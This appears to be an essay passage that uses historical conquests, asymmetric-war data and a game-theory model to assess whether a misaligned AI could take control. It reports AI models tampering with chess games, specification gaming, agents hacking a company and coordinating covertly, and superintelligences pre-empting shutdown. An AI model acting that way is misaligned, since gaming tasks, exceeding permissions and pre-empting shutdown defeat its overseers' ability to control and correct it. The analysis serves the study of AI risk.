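Cegłowski's examples refute the crude version of the capability-gap argument, that the more intelligent side can always destroy the other, but they are much weaker evidence about an opponent determined to do so. Australia sent three men against the emus, and it has never spent enough on rabbits for a serious attempt to remove them all. People have usually succeeded when they made the effort and the target had no refuge, with methods as simple as poisoned grain. A misaligned AI might make just as little effort if humans were only a nuisance to it, and many people could then survive as rats do, on land and food that it did not bother to defend. But they would have no more say in what happened around them than rats have in what happens to a city, and that would still be the loss of control that Russell describes.

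MIRI's rule that repeated encounters favour the more adaptive side also goes too far. Rats, rabbits and malaria mosquitoes have survived more than 70 years of chemical and biological attacks, and the technology most central to the reply has not left the laboratory. One could fairly attribute much of this to human caution, but then the outcome depends on what the stronger side is willing to do as well as on how clever it is.

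Humans share some of the pests' advantages. There are more than eight billion of them, they live on every continent, and they can eat almost anything. But they breed slowly. The fastest-growing countries grow by about 3.5% a year, so by the formula used for coyotes, a human population could lose at most 3.4% a year to an enemy without shrinking. That puts people much closer to elephants than to coyotes. Unlike rabbits, humans could notice the threat and respond to it, and they would have to depend on this because inherited resistance would develop too slowly to help against an attacker who could try something new each year.

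Remote places would be refuges only if the AI could not reach them or had no reason to. Unlike coyotes, most people also depend on power, water and deliveries that an opponent could cut off. People might still have some of the protection that rats have. We avoid drastic methods against rats partly because those methods would harm the people and animals around them. An AI that needed power stations, and people to run them, would have a similar reason to hold back until it could replace them.

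## Colonial conquests and defeats

A rat can learn to avoid a trap, but it can't build or buy one. People resisting colonial conquest often adopted the weapons and methods used against them. They captured the invaders' guns, learned to ride their horses and bought rifles from countries that wanted the invasion to fail.

These wars fall between contests among equals and contests between species. Both sides were human, and there is no good reason to think that the winners were more intelligent, so the wars can't show what a gap in thinking ability would do. But one side usually had better weapons, ships or organisation, sometimes by a wide margin, and the weaker side usually understood that it was under attack and tried to respond. The wars are therefore better evidence about whether people can adapt to an opponent with superior technology and more experience.

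### Small forces and large empires

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for AI Impacts, uses three conquests of the early 1500s to argue that a conqueror does not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. Some people doubt that an AI could take over because they think it would need that much of an advantage, since it would start in a laboratory with little money and few resources.

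Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés won over some of its subjects and enemies on the way to the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out, and he lost many of his men. He came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city.

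Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He arranged a meeting with the emperor, Atahualpa, ambushed his retinue and held him prisoner for months, giving orders through him. After killing Atahualpa, he ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to seize the Indian Ocean ports that controlled the richest trade in the world, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

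Kokotajlo considers it very unlikely that three such conquerors from the same small region, within a few decades, were all lucky or all geniuses. He thinks their technological advantage was too small to explain the results, since the Aztecs could kill a man in steel armour and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this kind of thing before. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast, while Atahualpa had never met an invader from another continent.

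In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as largely diplomatic. A conqueror needs to persuade people to obey him, and each victory brings allies for the next battle, so he never has to fight everyone at once. He concludes that an AI might not need futuristic weapons either. It could advise one human faction against another and become the real ruler, with the people who obeyed it putting down those who didn't.

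Kokotajlo's list of cases favours the argument more than the historical record does. He says that Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to capture Aden that year, and the Portuguese never managed to close the Red Sea to rival traders. Kokotajlo also says there were few failed attempts for each success, although he acknowledged in the talk that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led one of them. In 1528 he marched about 300 men into Florida, with much the same weapons and experience as Cortés's men. Four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. Narváez had no emperor to capture in Florida, as Cortés had in Mexico, and he made enemies of the people who could have fed his men.

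### Disease, civil war and allies

The first objection to Kokotajlo is that the Spaniards made up at most 1.2% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Most of the soldiers came from Tlaxcala and other city-states that had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. On this reading, the siege was the final battle of a Mexican war in which the Spaniards took part, and Spain gained control of the country afterwards by breaking its treaties with its allies.

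Native allies made up most of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, but Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs for decades without winning. The Spaniards brought horses, cannons and thirteen small sailing ships that took control of the lake around the city, and they gave peoples who distrusted each other a common leader. A thousand men can matter far more than their share of the army if the rest would not have fought together without them.

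The second objection is disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had organised the expulsion of the Spaniards. In the 1520s an epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir. Their deaths set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Matthew Barnett, one of the readers who raised this objection, argued that disease was the main cause of both conquests. He noted that Europeans took most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better weapons than the Incas. Africans had already been exposed to the diseases Europeans carried, while malaria killed many Europeans.

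Kokotajlo replied with a rough calculation. If disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a small force that took over a region 10,000 times its size would still have taken over the equivalent of one 1,000 times its size, which is almost as remarkable. Barnett answered that strength does not fall in proportion to population. An army that loses its commanders and half its messengers may be unable to act at all, and people who don't know what causes an epidemic may start blaming each other for it.

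Barnett is probably right about the effect on coordination, but the epidemics did not leave either empire helpless. The Aztecs held out for almost three months in 1521 against an enormous army. Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers within a few miles when Pizarro captured him, and they stayed put mainly because Pizarro had their emperor. Afonso had no help from plague, as Kokotajlo points out. But ports are much easier to seize than empires, so Afonso's success doesn't show that Pizarro would have conquered a healthy Peru.

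Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the criticism and added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims had been correct. In his follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he mentions starting with a 1,400-page classic from the nineteenth century. The book describes the campaigns in detail, but its author wrote long before historians studied the epidemics closely, so it is a weak reason for dropping a caveat about disease.

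The caveat seems right, and it makes the argument less reassuring than the critics may have intended. Neighbours often fight wars, and large empires normally had resentful subjects. In 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against some 50,000. He had bribed an enemy commander to stand aside. If an attacker with a modest advantage can usually find people willing to help, the weaker side may need unity more than a cleverer defence.

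### Historians who disagree about technology

The three conquests are part of a larger dispute about why Europeans came to rule most of the world. The usual explanation is the "military revolution". As Kinkel (2019) summarises it in a review, guns and new kinds of fortress forced competing European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to raise larger, better-trained armies, which required larger bureaucracies. On this account, these armies then defeated everyone else.

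J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, rejects this account in the article *Myths of military revolution* and in his book *Empires of the Weak*. The large, drilled armies that the theory describes never went overseas. Expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas were small, and Sharman attributes their success before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference towards powerful non-European states. The Portuguese, for example, held Macau from the 1550s because Chinese officials allowed them to. The East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, lost, and had to ask the emperor for a pardon.

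The pattern of conquests supports him. As StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* notes, the Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese all built large land empires in these centuries, while Europeans managed it only in the Americas, where disease did more than weapons. In Africa and Asia, Europeans mostly held small footholds on the coast. London Review Bookshop's summary of *Empires of the Weak* adds that Europeans dominated the sea partly because the great land powers were largely indifferent to it. This weakens Kokotajlo's example of Afonso, because the strongest states around the Indian Ocean had little interest in fighting over what he was taking. However, the Ottomans and the rulers of Egypt did send fleets against the Portuguese.

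The economic historian Philip Hoffman gives technology a larger role in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He compares European politics to a tournament. Rulers fought each other constantly, spent heavily on gunpowder weapons and copied whatever worked, so guns, ships and fortifications kept improving. China was often united, and its main enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use, so its rulers had less reason to develop guns. In Hoffman's account, Europeans got better at war mostly by fighting one another, much as Stockfish improves by playing other versions of itself. People in Peru or Java could not slow that process by adapting to it.

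Daniel Headrick, a historian of technology, made the best-known case that technology enabled Europe's nineteenth-century conquests in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Steamboats carried soldiers up rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and breech-loading rifles and machine guns let small units defeat large armies. He cites estimates that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and over 84% in 1914. His *Power over Peoples* (2010) goes back to 1400 and pays more attention to European failures, including those against peoples in the Americas who acquired horses and then held off Europeans for generations.

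The disagreement is mostly about the period before 1800, because Sharman limits his explanation to expansion before the Industrial Revolution. The speed of the change in the nineteenth century makes it hard to deny that industrial weapons and transport mattered. Colonial history therefore contains two different tests of adaptation. Before about 1800 the technological gap was modest and the weaker side could sometimes close it, but afterwards the gap kept widening while the weaker side tried to catch up.

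### Manco Inca and the Mapuche

Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536, less than four years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa. By then the Incas had learned to dig pits that broke horses' legs and to tangle the horses with bolas, which are stones tied together with cords. They let Spanish columns march into narrow mountain valleys and then rolled boulders down on them. By Kokotajlo's count, Manco's forces wiped out four columns of reinforcements this way. Manco fought on a captured horse, and his men used captured swords and some guns.

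He still failed to retake the capital, Cuzco, where fewer than 200 Spaniards held out for about ten months. The ambushes depended on steep terrain, and when an Inca army attacked Lima, on the flat coast, Spanish cavalry defeated it. Manco also faced other Incas. The historian Matthew Restall thinks the revolt would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces without the help of Andean allies, who numbered fewer than 1,000 at first and later more than 4,000, and included two of Manco's brothers. Manco withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where his successors kept a small independent state until the Spaniards captured the last of them, Túpac Amaru, in 1572.

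The Mapuche of southern Chile did much better. Pedro de Valdivia began his main invasion of their land in 1550. One of his grooms was a captured Mapuche youth called Lautaro, who learned how the Spaniards fought and how quickly their horses tired, and then escaped. In December 1553 Lautaro attacked Valdivia's force in waves, so that fresh warriors kept arriving while the horses wore out. The Mapuche killed Valdivia and all his men. They lengthened their pikes to fight cavalry, and within a few decades they had cavalry of their own.

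In December 1598 the Mapuche surprised and killed another Spanish governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who as a young officer had led the party that captured Túpac Amaru. Over the next few years the Spaniards abandoned all seven of their towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 they signed a treaty that accepted the river as a border. The Mapuche kept their independence until Chile and Argentina conquered them between the 1860s and the 1880s.

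Epidemics hit the Mapuche hard too, so escaping disease does not explain their victory. A better explanation is that they lived in many small communities that joined together for war, with no emperor whose capture would have made the rest surrender. Horses also suited them unusually well, because the animals bred on the grasslands and the Mapuche could maintain and increase their herds without buying anything from Spain. But it took the Mapuche nearly 50 years to expel the Spaniards after the first invasion, and they had that much time partly because Chile was poor and Spain had more profitable places to defend.

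### Māori earthworks against artillery

In the early nineteenth century Māori began to trade flax and potatoes for muskets, which they used in devastating wars against each other in the 1820s. Their fortified villages, called pā, had relied on wooden palisades and high ground. During these wars they added trenches to fire from and earth banks to stop bullets.

In 1845, a British force with several cannons attacked a pā (a fortified position) held by about 100 Māori at Ōhaeawai. The defenders had hung flax matting over the palisade, which hid the shell damage, and they sat out the bombardment in covered dugouts. They then fired from a trench behind the palisade at soldiers who couldn't see them. The British lost about 110 dead and wounded within minutes. A few days later the defenders left, since the pā had no value apart from the losses it caused, and they could build another.

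At Gate Pā in April 1864, about 1,700 British troops bombarded around 230 Māori for most of a day with some of the heaviest guns in the country. The earthworks protected the defenders, who let the assault party in and fired on it at close range, killing 31 and wounding 80. The weaker side had found a way to withstand artillery, the attackers' main technological advantage.

The British overcame Māori fortifications, or pā, without a better gun. In February 1864 they marched at night around a strong line of pā at Pāterangi, in the Waikato, to the farming district that fed the defenders. In June, less than two months after the battle of Gate Pā, they found its defenders digging a new position at Te Ranga, attacked before it was finished and killed more than 100 people. Māori fighters were also farmers and had to go home to plant and harvest, while Britain could keep more than 10,000 professional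 soldiers in New Zealand. Settlers outnumbered Māori by about 1860. The government later confiscated over a million hectares of Māori land.

The earthworks worked against every British attack on a finished pā of this kind, but they saved little of the land. An attacker with more soldiers and a steady food supply can avoid fighting where the defender is strong, and a defence tied to one place then has no effect on the war.

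### Rifles at Isandlwana, Adwa and Omdurman

On 22 January 1879 about 20,000 Zulus, fighting mostly with spears, overran a British camp at Isandlwana and killed more than 1,300 of the roughly 1,800 defenders. They succeeded largely because the British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had split his force, left the camp unfortified and gone looking for the enemy in the wrong place.

The British corrected these mistakes faster than the Zulus could exploit them. The Zulus had captured about a thousand modern rifles, but they had little time to practise and no way to make more cartridges. At Khambula in March, some 2,000 troops behind wagons and earthworks repelled a Zulu army of around 20,000. King Cetshwayo had told his commanders not to attack fortified positions, but the younger regiments attacked anyway. On 4 July, 163 days after Isandlwana, about 5,000 men in a square with artillery and two Gatling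 guns defeated the Zulus at Ulundi, the royal capital, in less than an hour. Fewer than 20 of the men in the square died, compared with more than 1,000 Zulus.

The engineer Frederick Lanchester later published a simple model that shows why rifles mattered more than courage in such battles. Suppose A soldiers fight B soldiers at long range. Each soldier on the first side puts a enemies out of action per minute, and each soldier on the second side b enemies. Each side's losses then depend on the size of the other:

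dA/dt = −b·B and dB/dt = −a·A

It follows that a·A² − b·B² stays constant during the battle, so the first side wins if

a·A² > b·B²

Numbers are squared because a larger force has more guns firing and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. But this holds only for soldiers who can hit the enemy from where they stand. For a man with a spear, *a* is close to zero until he reaches the enemy line, so adding more spearmen does little except give the other side more to shoot at.

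Ethiopia benefited from Lanchester's square law because it had acquired so many rifles. Menelik II began buying them while he was still king of the province of Shewa, and he had about twenty years to build up his stock. Ethiopians had also captured thousands from an invading Egyptian army in the 1870s. Italy itself supplied Menelik in the 1880s because it wanted an ally against the emperor at the time. In 1889 he became emperor and signed a treaty with Italy, but the Italian version made Ethiopia a protectorate. He rejected that claim and kept buying rifles, mostly from France and Russia, which were happy to see Italy fail.

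At Adwa on 1 March 1896, roughly 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, fought about 17,000 soldiers on the Italian side. Under the model, each Italian soldier would have had to be about 35 times as effective as each Ethiopian to offset this sixfold advantage in numbers. The Italians had better artillery and training, but their advantage was nowhere near that large. They also advanced at night in separate columns that lost touch with each other. The Ethiopians killed about 6,000 of them and captured some 3,000, and in October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. Emperor Menelik had persuaded rival nobles from several provinces to fight together, including the ruler of Tigray, whom the Italians had tried to win over.

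Two and a half years later, a similar confrontation in Sudan ended very differently. The followers of the Mahdi, a religious leader, had destroyed an army of about 10,000 Egyptians under a British officer in 1883, captured the capital, Khartoum, in 1885, and then ruled the country for over a decade. In 1896 Britain and Egypt began a slow invasion under Herbert Kitchener, who built a railway across the desert to supply it and brought gunboats up the Nile.

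At Omdurman on 2 September 1898, about 52,000 Sudanese attacked Kitchener's 26,000 troops across open ground in daylight. Most had spears and swords. Others had old captured rifles and poor cartridges made in local workshops. Kitchener had about 40 Maxim machine guns and even more artillery pieces. Around 11,000 Sudanese and 48 of Kitchener's troops died, a ratio of about 230 to 1. Almost nobody in the first attack came close enough to use a spear. Some Sudanese commanders had argued for attacking at night, when machine guns would have been much less effective, but their ruler had refused. A night attack might not have saved the state, but it would probably not have gone worse.

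The Sudanese had enough time to adapt, more than thirteen years after their first great victory, but they lacked a supplier of modern firearms. In 1890 the colonial powers had agreed in Brussels to restrict the sale of these weapons across most of Africa, and no outside power had much reason to arm the Mahdists. Ethiopia got around the restrictions because it had friendly governments in Europe and a route to the coast through a French colony.

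### How often the weaker side wins

Famous battles are a biased sample, so some researchers have counted wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) measured each side's strength as its population times the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He included only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year and in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The ratio was about 50 to 1 for the United States and North Vietnam in 1965.

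His 2005 book of the same name, *How the Weak Win Wars*, counts 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. The weaker side won 28.5% of them, and its share grew:

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The later figures are probably somewhat too high, since Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. He also measured size and ignored the quality of weapons. By his method, Cortés with his 500 men would have been by far the weaker side. The table therefore shows how often small countries hold out against large ones, which is only part of the question about capability gaps.

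Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes by the strategies the two sides use. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, as in a pitched battle. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to keep fighting. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through attacks on civilians, which he calls barbarism. He expected the stronger side to win when both use the same approach, because nothing then offsets its greater resources. When the approaches differ, he expected the war to drag on until the stronger side gives up.

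The results broadly fit the prediction. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, and the weaker side won 63% of those in which they differed. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the approaches matched and 4.9 years when they differed. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The percentages in the book come from 151 wars with matching approaches and only 22 with opposite ones, according to a reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013). The weaker side won about 35 of the first group and 14 of the second, so more than two-thirds of its victories came in wars that the theory predicted it would lose. Changes in strategy also explain little of the rise in the weaker side's win rate. The share of wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2% after 1950. At the success rates above,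 that would have raised the win rate by about 7 percentage points, but it rose by 39.

Guerrilla warfare also depends on what the stronger side is prepared to do. Arreguín-Toft describes Russia's war against the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, from 1830 to 1859. Chechen fighters ambushed Russian columns in the beech forests and disappeared before the Russians could respond. The Russians eventually cut the forests down and brought up heavy artillery to destroy the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed. In South Africa, the Boer commanders met in March 1900, after losing their first capital, to decide whether to fight on as guerrillas. They were almost evenly split, and what tipped the decision was their faith that the British would treat civilians decently. The British put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers surrendered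 in 1902. (The British also held many Black South Africans in camps, and thousands of them died as well.)

Another explanation, from the political scientist Andrew Mack, is that the stronger side cares less. A small country is fighting for survival, while voters or rival politicians in the large one may decide that the war isn't worth fighting. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states can be very determined, as Britain was in South Africa, where it thought its hold on India was at stake. He adds that Mack's theory can't explain why the weaker side wins more often now than it did in 1850. These are fair objections to treating the theory as a complete explanation, but it still describes how many of the later colonial wars ended. France, for example, left Algeria in 1962 even though its army had not been destroyed.

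Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but have done so much less often since the First World War. Lyall and Wilson attribute most of this decline to vehicles. A nineteenth-century army marched on foot and got much of its food from the surrounding villages, so its soldiers had to deal with local people and got to know them. A mechanised army brings its own fuel and food and has little contact with the population. It can't tell insurgents from bystanders, so it punishes the wrong people and creates new enemies.

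They found that more mechanised armies lost more often, as did occupying armies and those whose opponents had foreign support. Rough terrain did not seem to help insurgents. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–2004, one of which had many more vehicles, and found that the difference in how well each knew its area fitted their argument. The effect of vehicles is still hard to separate from other changes after 1918, such as nationalism, cheap automatic rifles and the growing damage to a government's reputation from killing civilians.

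If Lyall and Wilson are right, better technology can make the stronger side worse at one part of the contest, which helps the weaker side even if it does nothing clever. A misaligned AI seems unlikely to have this problem, because its advantage would probably include reading messages and keeping track of people, which mechanised armies were bad at.

### Weapons, time and the attacker's rivals

These wars differ in whether the weaker side could get the stronger side's weapons, how long it had to learn to use them, and whether the attacker had rivals willing to help the weaker side.

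| Defenders | Access to the attacker's weapons | Time before the decisive fighting | Attacker's rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs | A few captured swords | 2 years | Other Spaniards, whom Cortés recruited | Conquered in 1521 |
| Incas under Manco | Some horses and guns | Under 4 years | Spaniards who fought each other | Last refuge fell in 1572 |
| Mapuche | Large herds of horses | Nearly 50 years | Little help | Independent until the 1880s |
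| Māori | Muskets through trade | About 25 years | Private traders | Lost most of their land |
| Zulus | Old muskets, captured rifles | 6 months | None | Conquered in 1879 |
| Ethiopians | Tens of thousands of rifles | About 20 years | France and Russia | Won in 1896 |
| Sudanese Mahdists | Captured rifles, poor cartridges | 13 years | None who would sell | Conquered in 1898 |

Seven wars that differ in many other ways can't settle how much each condition matters, especially since historians remember these seven because something striking happened in them. But the two clearest successes had both time and plentiful weapons. The Zulus had neither, and the Mahdists had time but no supply of weapons. The Māori had time and muskets but still lost to an opponent that could send far more soldiers and settlers than they could match.

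Divisions among the attackers helped the defenders only when one of the attackers wanted to trade with them. Cortés and Pizarro both fought other Spaniards during their conquests, but neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could exploit this in time. The Aztecs learned of the quarrel between Cortés and the governor's men but had only a few weeks to act on it and faced a language barrier. Menelik, by contrast, had years to deal with several European governments, whose rivalry he understood well. In an AI conflict, copying the stronger side's tools would similarly depend on whether people had access to comparable systems and enough time to learn to use them.

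None of the defenders ever produced modern weapons in quantity, so the gap opened again as the attackers' industry advanced. Chile finished its conquest of the Mapuche in 1883 with repeating rifles, railways and the telegraph. The Mapuche could breed horses, but they could not produce these. Ethiopia's victory at Adwa kept Italy out for almost forty years, but Italy invaded again in October 1935 with aircraft, poison gas and an army that grew to several hundred thousand men. Britain and France had refused to sell the Ethiopians arms in the months before the invasion, and the Italians took Addis Ababa in seven months.

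## Changing the rules: what open conflict allows and games forbid

Menelik beat the Italians partly with rifles he had bought from their rivals. A chess player can't bring in extra pieces from outside the game, and a common reply to the chess analogy relies on this difference. Someone losing to Stockfish can close the laptop, pull the plug or tip over the board. The rules of chess count all of these as defeat, but the person is unharmed and the engine is off. On this view, humanity could do the same if it were losing to a misaligned AI.

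The idea of switching machines off is about as old as the worry about them. Russell quotes Alan Turing, who imagined people keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing doubted this would work, and thought that humans should feel greatly humbled even if it did.

The weaker side in an open contest has several ways to change the game:

- It can refuse to engage. Nobody has to let an AI run a power grid or an army. But a government that refuses may still face a neighbour that doesn't.
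- It can cut off power or access. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that an AI has to obey the law of conservation of energy however intelligent it is, so it would need an energy industry like ours. Power stations and data centres are large and hard to hide.
- It can bring in third parties, as Menelik did. Against an AI these might be other governments, rival companies or other AI systems. Cortés did the same from the other side, with far more allies than soldiers of his own.
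- It can change the stakes. Gorongosa's tuskless females survived because killing them no longer paid. Even in chess, a player whose private aim is to capture five of Stockfish's pawns can often manage it and lose the game. People could offer an AI a deal, or threaten to destroy something it needs.
- It can retreat to ground where the other side's skill counts for less, as Chechen fighters did in the beech forests. People could go back to paper records, meetings in person and equipment that works by hand, though all of these are slow and expensive.

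Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly write on the blog Windows on Theory that humans in such a conflict, unlike chess players, will use every tool they have. Stockfish could not respond to any of this because it can only move chess pieces, but an AI acting in the world might be able to.

### A small game with a shut-down move

A game with two choices for each side shows what happens when both sides get new moves. The figures are invented and give the stronger side's chance of winning.

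| | Weaker side plays on | Weaker side tries a shut-down |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side plays normally | 99% | 30% |
| Stronger side pre-empts the shut-down | 80% | 85% |

In the closed game only the top left figure matters, and the stronger side wins 99% of the time. If the weaker side gains a shut-down move and the stronger side has no answer, the weaker side uses it every time and the stronger side's win rate falls to 30%. People who talk about pulling the plug have this situation in mind.

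Now suppose the stronger side can prepare for the shut-down, for example by securing another source of power. Preparing takes effort and may be noticed, so the stronger side wins only 80% of the time if the weaker side plays on. If the weaker side tries a shut-down, the attempt usually fails and the stronger side wins 85% of the time.

Neither side now has a choice that is always best. If the stronger side always prepares, the weaker side does better by playing on, and if the weaker side always plays on, the stronger side has no reason to prepare. Both should therefore choose at random, as in Kuhn poker. If p is the probability that the stronger side plays normally, it should set p so that its chance of winning is the same whatever the weaker side does:

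99p + 80(1 − p) = 30p + 85(1 − p)

This gives p = 5/74, or about 7%, so the stronger side prepares about 93% of the time. Its chance of winning is 80 + 19 × 5/74, or about 81%. The weaker side should try a shut-down about 26% of the time. By the minimax theorem, neither side can improve on this result if the other plays optimally.

The shut-down move cut the stronger side's chance of winning by 69 percentage points, and the move that pre-empts it restored 51 of those points. The weaker side still has a 19% chance instead of its original 1%. In a two-player zero-sum game, an extra move never hurts the player who gets it, because he can ignore it. Allowing new moves therefore doesn't inherently favour either side, and the result depends on who finds the better ones.

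The table also shows which kind of off switch is worth having.

| Change to the invented figures | Stronger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| A shut-down always works against an unprepared opponent (30 becomes 0) | 81% |
| Preparing is more likely to give the stronger side away (80 becomes 50) | 66% |
| A shut-down works better against a prepared opponent (85 becomes 60) | 60% |

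Perfecting the switch against an unsuspecting opponent makes almost no difference, since a capable opponent will usually expect it. It helps much more to have a switch that still works after the opponent has prepared, or to make the preparations easier to detect. This was also the crux of the argument over handicap chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence to pre-empt attempts to shut it down. In remarks reported in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, he asks why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity", although they had reasons to. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better. The comparison is somewhat weak, because chimpanzees never had a switch and could not have known they would need one. Humans build the machines, choose where to put them and have some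 idea of the danger. They can therefore act first, but this advantage is much smaller once an AI is able to prepare.

Conitzer thinks a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans could not have imagined, so he uses ants to illustrate the point. If he is right, the real table has rows that the weaker side cannot see. People who know only the top row would believe they had cut the AI's chances to 30% when the true figure was 81% or more.

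Having an extra move can also hurt a player when the game isn't zero-sum. For example, being able to open the safe makes a cashier worth threatening. Likewise, people's ability to shut an AI down could give it a reason to strike first.

### Which game the superintelligence is supposed to win

People can agree about the arithmetic and still disagree about which game describes their situation, as happened in the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a May 2025 LessWrong post about the limits of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. One commenter wrote that he could beat Stockfish if it started without its queen. He suggested that interpretability and other safeguards could likewise give people enough of an advantage to beat a rogue superintelligence.

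One reply was that Stockfish does badly without its queen because it was built for normal chess, whereas a superintelligence would have learned about the real world, including its safeguards. The first commenter guessed that humans would still reliably beat an engine that started without its queen, even after trillions of dollars of training, although Leela could already beat most players with that handicap.

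Another participant thought the whole analogy was wrong, because Stockfish can't edit the position or take its opponent's wallet, while a superintelligence asked to win at queen odds could cheat in ways nobody expected. He was confident that a superintelligence would win a "fair game", by which he meant "the objective in the broader world, not capturing the king".

The first commenter agreed that people should think harder about which game they are in, and concluded hopefully that they have a chance as long as they keep the game unbalanced in their favour. An AI could undo this by escaping from the laboratory and running on millions of hacked computers. That part of the exchange ended with the point that everyone agrees a human can beat a god at a sufficiently unbalanced game, but that this isn't very useful, because it is hard to tell how unbalanced the game has to be.

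The critic seems right that the contest would take place in the wider world, although his confidence about who would win rests on the record of chess engines. The word "fair" also obscures the fact that chess players start with equal pieces, while humans would hold nearly all the power stations, factories and armies at the start of a conflict with an AI.

One commenter had played Leela many times at queen odds and mostly lost, even when he tried to force exchanges. He considered memorising one opening in depth, since the program does not remember earlier games, but using an engine to find that opening would have felt like cheating to him. Players avoid such help because they want the game to mean something, and neither side would have that reason in a struggle for control.

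### AI systems that left the intended game

Some AI systems have already won, or tried to win, by means their testers did not intend. In 2025 researchers at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, asked language models to beat Stockfish at chess, which none of the models could do by playing well. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, tampered with the game in a substantial share of the trials. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. Two models not trained to reason this way, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried something similar only after the researchers hinted that normal play would not succeed.

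The researchers could read the models' working notes. Schneier's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* quotes o1-preview, which was losing, as writing that it needed "to completely pivot" its approach. It wrote that its task was to win, which did not necessarily mean winning fairly. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reports that some models used Stockfish itself for help.

The study supports both sides of the argument about AI risk. The language models were much weaker at chess than Stockfish, and they went outside the rules, as sceptics say a losing human would. Stockfish could not prevent this because it can only make chess moves. The study therefore resembles the top row of the table, with the AI models as the weaker side. It is also evidence that a future AI would not follow the rules just because people expected it to.

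A fair objection is that the test invited this behaviour. As *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* notes, it puts honesty in conflict with reaching the goal, which most tasks don't do. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested systems from all the leading AI companies for specification gaming, satisfying the wording of a task in a way its designers did not intend, and found that all the companies' models still did it.

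Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces reasoning models, increased the behaviour substantially. Models also did it more often when set to reason for longer, and standard countermeasures applied at run time did not fully eliminate it. The researchers had no access to the companies' training, so they could not tell whether models had learned particular tricks there or a general way of reasoning that leads to them. Either way, the finding about longer reasoning is worrying because it suggests that models may leave the intended game more often as their reasoning improves.

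*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI testing organisation METR, describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents under test hacked a real company, Hugging Face, over several days and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the developers, comparing them to someone who sends a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. He may well be right about the blame, but the incident is still relevant here because a contest the developers meant to be closed turned out to be open.

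### What a shut-down requires

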